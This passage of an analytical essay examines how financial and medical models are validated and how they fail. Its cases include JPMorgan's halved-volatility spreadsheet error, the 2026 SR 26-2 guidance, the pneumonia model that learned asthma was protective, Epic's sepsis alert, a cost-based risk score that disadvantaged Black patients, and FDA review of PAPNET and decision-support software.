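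JPMorgan's task force described in January 2013 how the new model had passed review. Its developer had never built a VaR model before and worked for the office whose risk the model measured. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures between them by hand. The bank's review group knew this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The reviewers did little testing of their own against past losses, and the task force found some evidence that they had hurried because the office was pressing them.

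One spreadsheet contained a simple error. To measure how much a rate had moved, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the actual one gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement came out at half its true size, and the market looked half as volatile. The task force concluded that this had lowered the VaR but could not say by how much, because the two models also differed in other ways.

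Recalculating one row by hand would have exposed the error, but reading the documentation would not have, because the intended formula was sound. Nine months earlier, in guidance that applied to JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve and OCC had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to such problems.

Back-testing, the comparison of a model's forecasts with later results, should also catch an error this large. If daily profits follow a normal distribution and a mistake halves the VaR, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. After 40 trading days, the bank would expect eight such losses instead of two. Smaller errors are much harder to find. Losses should exceed a stricter, 99% VaR on one day in a hundred. If they really exceed it on two, a bank will still see four or fewer breaches in about 44% of years, and international banking rules treat up to four as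 acceptable.

JPMorgan's data on outcomes were unreliable too. The traders valued their own positions, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by 459 million dollars because it no longer trusted those values. Any back-test that used them would have understated the losses. In early 2012, another of the bank's risk models projected a possible loss of 6.3 billion dollars over a year, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as garbage.

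In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The failure was more one of effective challenge than of mathematics. The developer lacked experience, the reviewers had the authority to reject the model but did not, and staff explained away the warning they had. Opacity played almost no part, because anyone with access could open the spreadsheets.

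Showing that validation works is much harder. A model that a validator stops causes no losses for the Senate to investigate, and banks' validation reports and examiners' findings are confidential. One bad failure shows that a large bank could complete the formal steps of validation and still approve a model with an arithmetic mistake, but it doesn't show how many other failures the same process prevented.

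### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and the main steps, but gives banks more freedom in how they carry them out.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, with extra controls | Also for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
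| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Main audience | All banks, with less expected of small ones | Banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now ask banks to rank models by materiality, meaning how much depends on a model and what it is used for. A bank may need only to list and monitor a model with little materiality. Smaller banks can mostly ignore the guidance unless they rely heavily on complex models.

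The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that involve no statistical, economic or financial theory. It would have excluded Robodebt's averaging but still covered JPMorgan's VaR model, which ran on spreadsheets but applied statistical theory. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to control estimation errors, but a rule can be badly wrong without estimating anything. A bank with thousands of overlapping rules will now need another reason to check them.

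The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, but in practice banks had treated SR 11-7 as something close to law.

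### Relief or lost leverage

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, had called for the repeal of SR 11-7. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the Fed's case for the change. She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and should concentrate on material financial risks. On this view, a validator who has to re-approve a branch-staffing forecast has less time for the model that estimates the bank's loan losses. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate models every year.

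Senior model risk executives, who run validation at American banks, opposed repealing SR 11-7 and wanted consistent supervision, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. After the guidance was replaced, one of them described "a state of mass confusion" in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, although banks also welcomed the chance to decide which models to review first.

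These executives' jobs depend on validation, so their support for it is weak evidence that it works, but they are better placed than most to know where their authority comes from. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model has more leverage if the bank expects an examiner to object too. JPMorgan's reviewers gave in to the business even with the 2011 guidance behind them. The regulators' remaining power mostly takes effect after the harm is done. JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties in September 2013, including $300 million to the OCC for unsafe and unsound practices, more than a year after the trades went wrong.

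The argument for relief is convincing for minor models, and the agencies could have addressed it by ranking models by materiality and dropping the annual review. They did not also have to promise not to criticise banks that ignore the rest. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, because the policies could hamper oversight of risks from AI.

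### The models left outside

SR 26-2 applies to neural networks that score loans or payments but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies say both are too new and fast-changing for this guidance. Banks must still control them through their ordinary risk management. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to address the risks.

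In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and it did not appear to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, three top American regulators have questioned banks about advanced models, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

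On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on its own, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much power it has to act, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is a better guide to risk than the definition in SR 26-2, under which the simple agent's rules might not count as a model.

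The framework borrows some of the older validation principles but lets banks adapt them to systems that can give different answers to the same question, or that a vendor keeps updating. It creates no expectations that a bank must meet, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a separate set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. Their umbrella group published it in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

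## Medical triage: errors hidden inside accurate models

A triage model, which ranks patients by how urgently they need attention, can fit the records closely and still give dangerous advice. This is because doctors give the most care to the patients they think are in danger, and that care changes the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A bank can check a credit model by waiting a year and counting the defaults, but a hospital's death count also reflects the care its patients received.

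### Counting abnormal signs

Hospitals screened for sepsis long before they had learned models. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The traditional screen counts four signs:

| Sign | Abnormal if |
|---|---|
| Temperature | above 38°C or below 36°C |
| Heart rate | above 90 beats a minute |
| Breathing | above 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood |
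| White blood cells | above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre, or more than 10% immature cells |

A patient has systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) if they meet two or more of four criteria, which include a temperature above 38°C and a pulse above 90. In 1991, specialists agreed to define sepsis as SIRS plus an infection. A patient with a temperature of 38.4°C and a pulse of 96 meets the SIRS rule, and any nurse can see that the same patient with a pulse of 88 and no other signs would not.

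The rule's weakness is just as easy to see, since pain and fear also speed up the pulse and breathing. *Incidence and Prognostic Value of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome and Organ Dysfunctions in Ward Patients* (Churpek et al., 2015) found that almost half of ward patients met the rule at some point during their stay. The rule also misses patients. *Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome Criteria in Defining Severe Sepsis* (Kaukonen et al., 2015) found that one in eight intensive care patients with both an infection and organ failure had fewer than the two signs it requires. A more accurate model could clearly help, even if it were harder to understand.

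### Asthma in the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tested whether a model could predict which pneumonia patients would be safe at home. Hospital care cost roughly twenty times as much as home care, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The eight performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

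Neural networks seemed to do much better than logistic regression at predicting death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care in a second set of records, from 2,287 patients at five institutions in the United States and Canada. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.774 for logistic regression and 0.863 for the best neural model, which averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each.

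That gap is larger than what a hospital would lose by insisting on a readable model. The logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, which suggests a problem in the fitting, perhaps in the choice of variables. A set of 35 if-then rules, short enough for a doctor to read, reached 0.851. With only 686 test patients, the difference between the rules and the network could easily be due to chance.

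Still, the network had the best score, and the team considered it for a clinical trial. They changed their minds because of a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted asthmatics at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also noticed trouble breathing earlier and sought help sooner.

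Invented figures show why a test on past patients would not expose the problem:

| | Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths if all stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 60 | 200 |
| No asthma | 1,000 | 110 | 130 |

The records contain only deaths that occurred under usual care, so a model trained on them will rank asthmatics as the safer group. The test patients received the same care, so the ranking holds in the test data too, and a model that uses asthma this way gets a higher AUC than one that leaves it out. If doctors then sent all the asthmatics home, 140 more of them would die.

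The team knew that records of hospital patients can only show who survives in hospital, and warned of this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule learner. Asthma was one of the 47 facts they used about each patient, but the paper doesn't report the asthma rule. It does show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a triage model. The rule set with the fewest errors classified 90% of patients correctly, but it called 99% of all patients low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. To get a rule set that doctors might use, the team had to treat a missed death as 30 times worse than a needless admission. That rule set classified only 45% of patients correctly, but of the 1,521 it called low-risk, 15 died.

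The same gap in the records weakens the case for the network. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following its advice could save American emergency departments about $1.5 billion a year. Of the 686 test patients, the network would have sent home 394, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, five of whom also had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the network's 394 in hospital, and the estimate assumes that these patients would have done just as well at home. The paper states this assumption, which would probably have been false for asthmatics.

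The team could have fixed the network's error about asthma fairly easily, for example by retraining it without asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team held the network back because they had no way of knowing what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, if they too had done well because they got prompt care. The team preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but stored it in a single weight that anyone could change.

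The people who built the network found its probable fault by reading the rules that a different model had learned from the same patients. They were lucky that one of those rules revealed it. The rule learner produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, and Caruana now believes the network had learned that those were protective too.

### Editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients of the 1997 study in 2015, with the readable model described earlier. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and its formula is

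log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the chance of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one fact, and each fᵢⱼ is the heat map for a pair of facts. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The algorithm first fits the single curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and adds the best few. The finished model's AUC was 0.014 higher than that of logistic regression.

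The curves can take shapes no one would have thought to specify. Risk was flat up to age 50, climbed steeply from 66 to 90 and then levelled off. Doctors had carefully divided age and the other measurements into bands for the logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model those bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its advantage over the regression may come from the curves.

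The model again gave asthma a negative score. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 and a patient's terms add up to −2.2, which means a 10% chance of death. Deleting the term raises the sum to −1.9 and the chance to 13%. If a doctor instead redraws it as +0.3, the sum is −1.6 and the chance is 17%. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average prediction.

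Doctors cannot tell from the records whether 13%, 17% or some much higher figure is right, because the records contain no asthmatics who went untreated. They have to supply that number from other knowledge. Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model would be worse, because related variables such as wheezing could pick up part of asthma's effect, which would then be harder to spot. Caruana recommends keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the fitted model.

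Whether to edit the model depends on its use. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside should keep the negative score for asthma, because asthmatics do get that care and survive, but a doctor deciding whom to send home should remove it.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The curve for heart rate looked odd, and 91% of patients turned out to have a recorded rate of zero. The database had stored both normal and missing values as zero, so it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered ordinary heart rates would have been using the model on values absent from its training data. The AUC did not reveal this problem because it was calculated from records with the same coding.

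### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the medical records software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it added a sepsis alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals switched on. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a method that keeps weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It was simpler than the pneumonia networks, but Epic treated it as proprietary. It scored each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a cut-off the hospital had chosen.

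Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on patients at their own hospital, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes. They did not need the formula, because the hospital already had the scores and the medical records. Their study, which appeared in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

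| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It caught 843 cases, while picking the same number of patients at random would have caught about 460, so it did better than chance, though not by much. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of those 843 patients. Only 183 had not received them in time, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

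The AUC was 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Singh attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practice varies between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics or a lab test. The Michigan team used a clinical definition close to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had acted.

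A model built on Epic's definitions learns to predict what doctors will notice at about the time they notice it, much as the networks for detecting money laundering learned from investigators' past reports. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis makes the model look accurate in testing but gives the doctor no new information.

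Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study and called its set-up hypothetical. Epic argued that the cut-off would suit a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms. The company added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it.

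A higher cut-off would indeed have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Epic had a stronger argument when it said that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients, and Singh himself said that the company's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that published tests of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

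Publishing the formula would have helped somewhat, because any doctor who read it would have seen antibiotics among the inputs and asked why. But the billing codes were in the training data, and no one could have found them by reading the weights. Finding that fault required either a candid description of how Epic built the model or a test like Michigan's. Any large customer could have run such a test, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

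### Cost in place of illness

A model can also accurately predict the wrong target. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the programme.

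The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among patients at the score threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Lab results and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' conditions were less well controlled. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker than a white patient to get the same help.

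The score actually predicted patients' medical costs, and it did so about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. For example, two hypothetical patients might each cost 8,000 dollars next year, one with three illnesses who sees a doctor every month and another with four who can't get time off work for appointments. The model would correctly predict the same cost for both, and so give them the same score even though the second patient has more illnesses.

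Cost had seemed a sensible choice to the developers because sick people cost more, insurers record every payment, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. Checking the cost forecasts would not have revealed the harm. The researchers found it because they also had data on patients' illnesses, a second measure of need, and could compare how ill patients of different races were at the same score. Like the effects test in lending, this comparison required the model's outputs, the outcomes and people's race, but not the model's formula.

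Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital removed the gap, the share of Black patients among those it automatically considered would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer, which they contacted, confirmed the result on its own national data set. Together they tried a new target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This changed only one column of the training data, and adjusting the old model's weights one at a time could hardly have achieved the same result.

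### Should a high-stakes model have to be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that hospitals and courts should stop using opaque models wherever a readable one does as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that readable models usually do as well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. She doesn't consider explaining an opaque model afterwards a substitute, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. As a milder measure, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would be.

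The philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, responds to such demands in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Many treatments that made theoretical sense have also failed in trials. London concludes that hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a model is accurate and reliable at a specific task, because patients would be harmed if hospitals insisted on readable models and lost accuracy as a result.

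The pneumonia work supports Rudin's view on accuracy. Caruana reports that the readable model of 2015 matched the best of the old networks. Caruana and colleagues got a similar result on a much larger problem, predicting which of 100,823 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model's AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of the best opaque model. But their model used 3,956 facts and had more than 4,000 terms. No doctor will read them all, so the researchers suggest showing the few that matter most for each patient. A misleading term like the one for asthma could go unnoticed for years if it never ranked near the top for any patient.

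London can fairly answer that the pneumonia network had never passed the right test. Its AUC measured how well it predicted deaths under usual care, but doctors needed to know which patients would be safe at home. Cooper and colleagues proposed a proper test in their 1997 paper, which was to give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

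Even that trial might have missed the asthma problem. Suppose each arm has 2,000 patients, and about 220 in each would normally die. In the arm with the model, doctors send home 50 asthmatics whom they would otherwise have admitted, and seven of them die as a result. Chance alone could easily make the arms differ by 20 deaths, so nobody would notice the seven. A real benefit to other patients could also hide them. To find the problem, researchers would have to analyze asthmatics separately, and they would need to suspect asthma first. Reading the model is an easy way to find out which groups to worry about.

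Reading the model would have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study far less. A doctor who checked every weight would have found that diabetes and heart failure correctly raise the score. The unfairness came from using the model to predict cost, and it showed up only when someone compared patients. A readable model can therefore pass expert inspection and still need the kind of outcome test that London wants. Rudin's milder proposal seems the better rule for hospitals because it shows buyers how much accuracy an opaque model adds. They can then decide whether that accuracy is worth giving up the chance to find another error like the asthma term.

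### The second Epic model in the emergency department

In 2022 Epic did the opposite of what Rudin recommends and replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Epic also addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and let hospitals refit the model to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the old one.

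Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. In the cases it caught, its score typically rose between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Since Epic changed so much at once, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the trees. A readable model with the same improvements might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

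The model was most accurate where most sepsis began in the emergency department:

| Health system | Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A Michigan hospital that used Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarest there.

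These figures leave out the patients for whom emergency triage matters most. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded people who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. A nurse at the front desk still has to assess them using judgement and a count of abnormal signs.

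How well the model does for everyone else depends heavily on how it is evaluated. Tuttle and colleagues tested it on 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays near Boston while it ran silently, so its alerts could not influence the doctors. They first used the common method, which takes one score per patient. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for patients who did not, it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

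This method makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a patient sets off an alert on each of the first four days and develops sepsis on the fifth. The four early alerts were false when staff received them, but the method discards them. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The average AUC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated a hospital that, like many, mutes a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

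The Boston hospitals had not refitted the model to their own patients, which probably explains part of the drop. At the four systems that had refitted it, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted every score and looked 12 hours ahead. Even there, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within those 12 hours.

London's standard requires evidence about the task, and a sepsis alarm's task is to get patients treated in time to save them. Neither study measured whether the alarm did this. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to detect an effect on deaths, and in Boston nobody saw the alerts. The method Wong and colleagues used may also make the model look better than it is, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a doctor who has just seen an alert is more likely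 to order both.

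## How medical regulators approve models they cannot read

Alex John London asked for careful evidence that a medical model is reliable at a specific task, which is roughly what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required of opaque medical software since the 1990s. A company states what its product is for, who will use it and on which patients, then tests it in that use and submits the results. If the evidence is good enough, the FDA approves the product for that use only, and the company needs new evidence before it can sell it for another. The company does not have to explain what each weight in the model does. Most medical AI reaches the market by a less demanding route, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, but the stated use still limits what the company may sell it for.

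### PAPNET, a second reader of smears

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix that laboratories search for cancer and the changes that precede it. In the 1990s a technician did this by eye, scanning tens of thousands of cells for perhaps a handful of abnormal ones. Laboratories missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*.

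Neuromedical Systems, a New York company, built PAPNET to recheck these slides. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) describes how it worked. An automated microscope with a video camera scanned the slide, a neural network ranked the images, and the system saved the 128 most suspicious. A technician viewed these on a screen and went back to the slide if anything looked wrong. The technician could judge every saved image but couldn't tell what the network had missed, so only a trial could measure how much it missed.

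The FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994) advised companies running such a trial to define the intended use, then test the production version of the device, not a prototype, at three to five sites, only one of which could be their own. People reading slides with the device should not know the result of the ordinary reading. The best proof of accuracy was what later happened to the patient, and the next best was a biopsy. For devices that read ordinary smears, the FDA would also accept a comparison with experts' readings of the same slides. None of these tests depends on how a device reaches its result, so they suit a neural network as well as a rule system.

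Neuromedical Systems applied in September 1994. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* describes a trial at ten laboratories with 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients. The FDA said that in a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones. The company also re-examined old smears that laboratories had read as negative, from 228 women who had cervical cancer or advanced precancerous changes. Koss, Sherman and colleagues report in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* that PAPNET revealed missed abnormalities in 72 of these women, or 44 excluding borderline findings. It also revealed precancerous changes in 127 of 9,666 negative control smears.

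Koss and colleagues compared PAPNET with the laboratories' past performance, not with a fresh manual rereading of the same slides, which would also have found some of the missed cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that PAPNET could find missed cases, but weaker evidence that it was better at this than a second technician would have been.

The FDA approved PAPNET on 8 November 1995. According to the FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), laboratories could use it only to recheck smears that people had already reported as negative, and only in addition to their normal quality checks.

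An invented example shows how much this limit matters. Of 10,000 smears, 400 are abnormal, and technicians find 280 of them. With a network's help, users find 60% of abnormal smears, and the network's misses are unrelated to the technicians' misses. If the laboratory uses the network to recheck the smears that technicians called negative, it finds another 72, for a total of 352. If the network replaces the first reading, the laboratory finds only 240, which is 40 fewer than the technicians found without it.

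Rechecking can still do harm if it leads to needless follow-up tests, or if technicians grow careless because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes. Farnsworth and colleagues thought their own technicians had become more cautious, knowing that a computer would examine every slide they passed.

### Small gains at a high price

Farnsworth and colleagues, who had no financial tie to the company, used PAPNET to recheck the 54,658 smears that their Sydney laboratory had read as negative over eight months in 1995. They reclassified 266 as abnormal, which increased the number of abnormal smears by 7%. The company claimed increases of up to 30%. Biopsies confirmed 22 advanced precancerous lesions that the first reading had missed. Finding each one would have cost about $50,000, based on the price of about $20 a slide reported by The Spokesman-Review.

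*Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) reports worse results from 5,478 negative smears at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington. PAPNET marked 1,614 of them for further review, and a panel of technicians and pathologists reclassified six, all into borderline categories. At Sydney's rate, the panel would have found about 23 smears with definite precancerous changes. Either the first readers had missed fewer or the panel was stricter. The pathologists estimated that each additional finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781. JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998) gives a figure of $1,065 for rereading by hand.

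AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, an evidence review for the US government, attributes about two-thirds of false negatives to the sampling of cells, so rereading the slides could not have caught most missed cases.

The economic case was stronger for first reading, where PAPNET could save labour, but the FDA had not approved that use. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet, 1999) reports a British trial on 21,700 smears. Screeners correctly identified 82% of abnormal smears with PAPNET and 83% without it, and the average time per smear fell from 10.4 minutes to 3.9. They also correctly identified 77% of negative smears with PAPNET and 42% without it. But the independent reviewers checked 2,906 abnormal smears and only 298 negative ones, so those last two figures are weak evidence about routine screening. A later trial on 21,747 smears found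 no significant difference in accuracy, and *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* (French, 2004) concluded that laboratories should choose between the methods on cost.

Neuromedical Systems had filed for bankruptcy by the time the British results came out in April 1999. Investors had once valued the company at 400 million dollars, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*, and two competitors were trying to buy its intellectual property for about 12 million. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* notes that rescreening with PAPNET cost 30 to 40 dollars a smear and that laboratories had to send their slides to the company. The rival AutoPap system ran in the laboratory for an extra 8 to 12 dollars. Price and inconvenience seem to explain PAPNET's failure better than opacity does.

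Much of the evidence lost its practical value when the product it concerned went off sale. Willis, Barton and colleagues reviewed the field for Britain's health service in *Cervical screening programmes* (2005). AutoPap was then the only machine on sale, and none of the studies they included had tested the version a hospital could buy. They thought the research had probably made the general case for automation, though barely, but they could not recommend the available machine. An engineer can compare two readable rule systems line by line to see whether evidence about one applies to the other, but if the machines are opaque, someone has to run another trial.

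### Software that a doctor can check

Some medical software can avoid FDA review altogether. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or treatment guidelines.
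3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. This version, dated 29 January, replaced one the FDA had issued on 6 January.

In principle, a neural network could meet the fourth condition even if no doctor can follow its calculation. The FDA recommends that vendors tell doctors what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which data are missing for the patient in question. It lists machine learning among the methods a vendor might describe, and asks for the same plain-language account whether or not the software is proprietary.

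In one of the FDA's examples, software counts as a device because its vendor discloses too little. The software reads a patient's record and suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider its suggestions. But the vendor does not adequately disclose the inputs, say whether the test data were independent of the training data, or show which variables influenced a recommendation.

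This rule discourages secrecy, since a vendor must either inform doctors or satisfy the regulator. But if the vendor chooses to inform doctors, no one checks the information first. Tools for explaining credit models often identify different facts as most important, and a list of the key variables in a diagnosis could be just as unreliable.

The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, however much the vendor discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to depend too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA reasons that this bias grows when a doctor has no time to consider other information.

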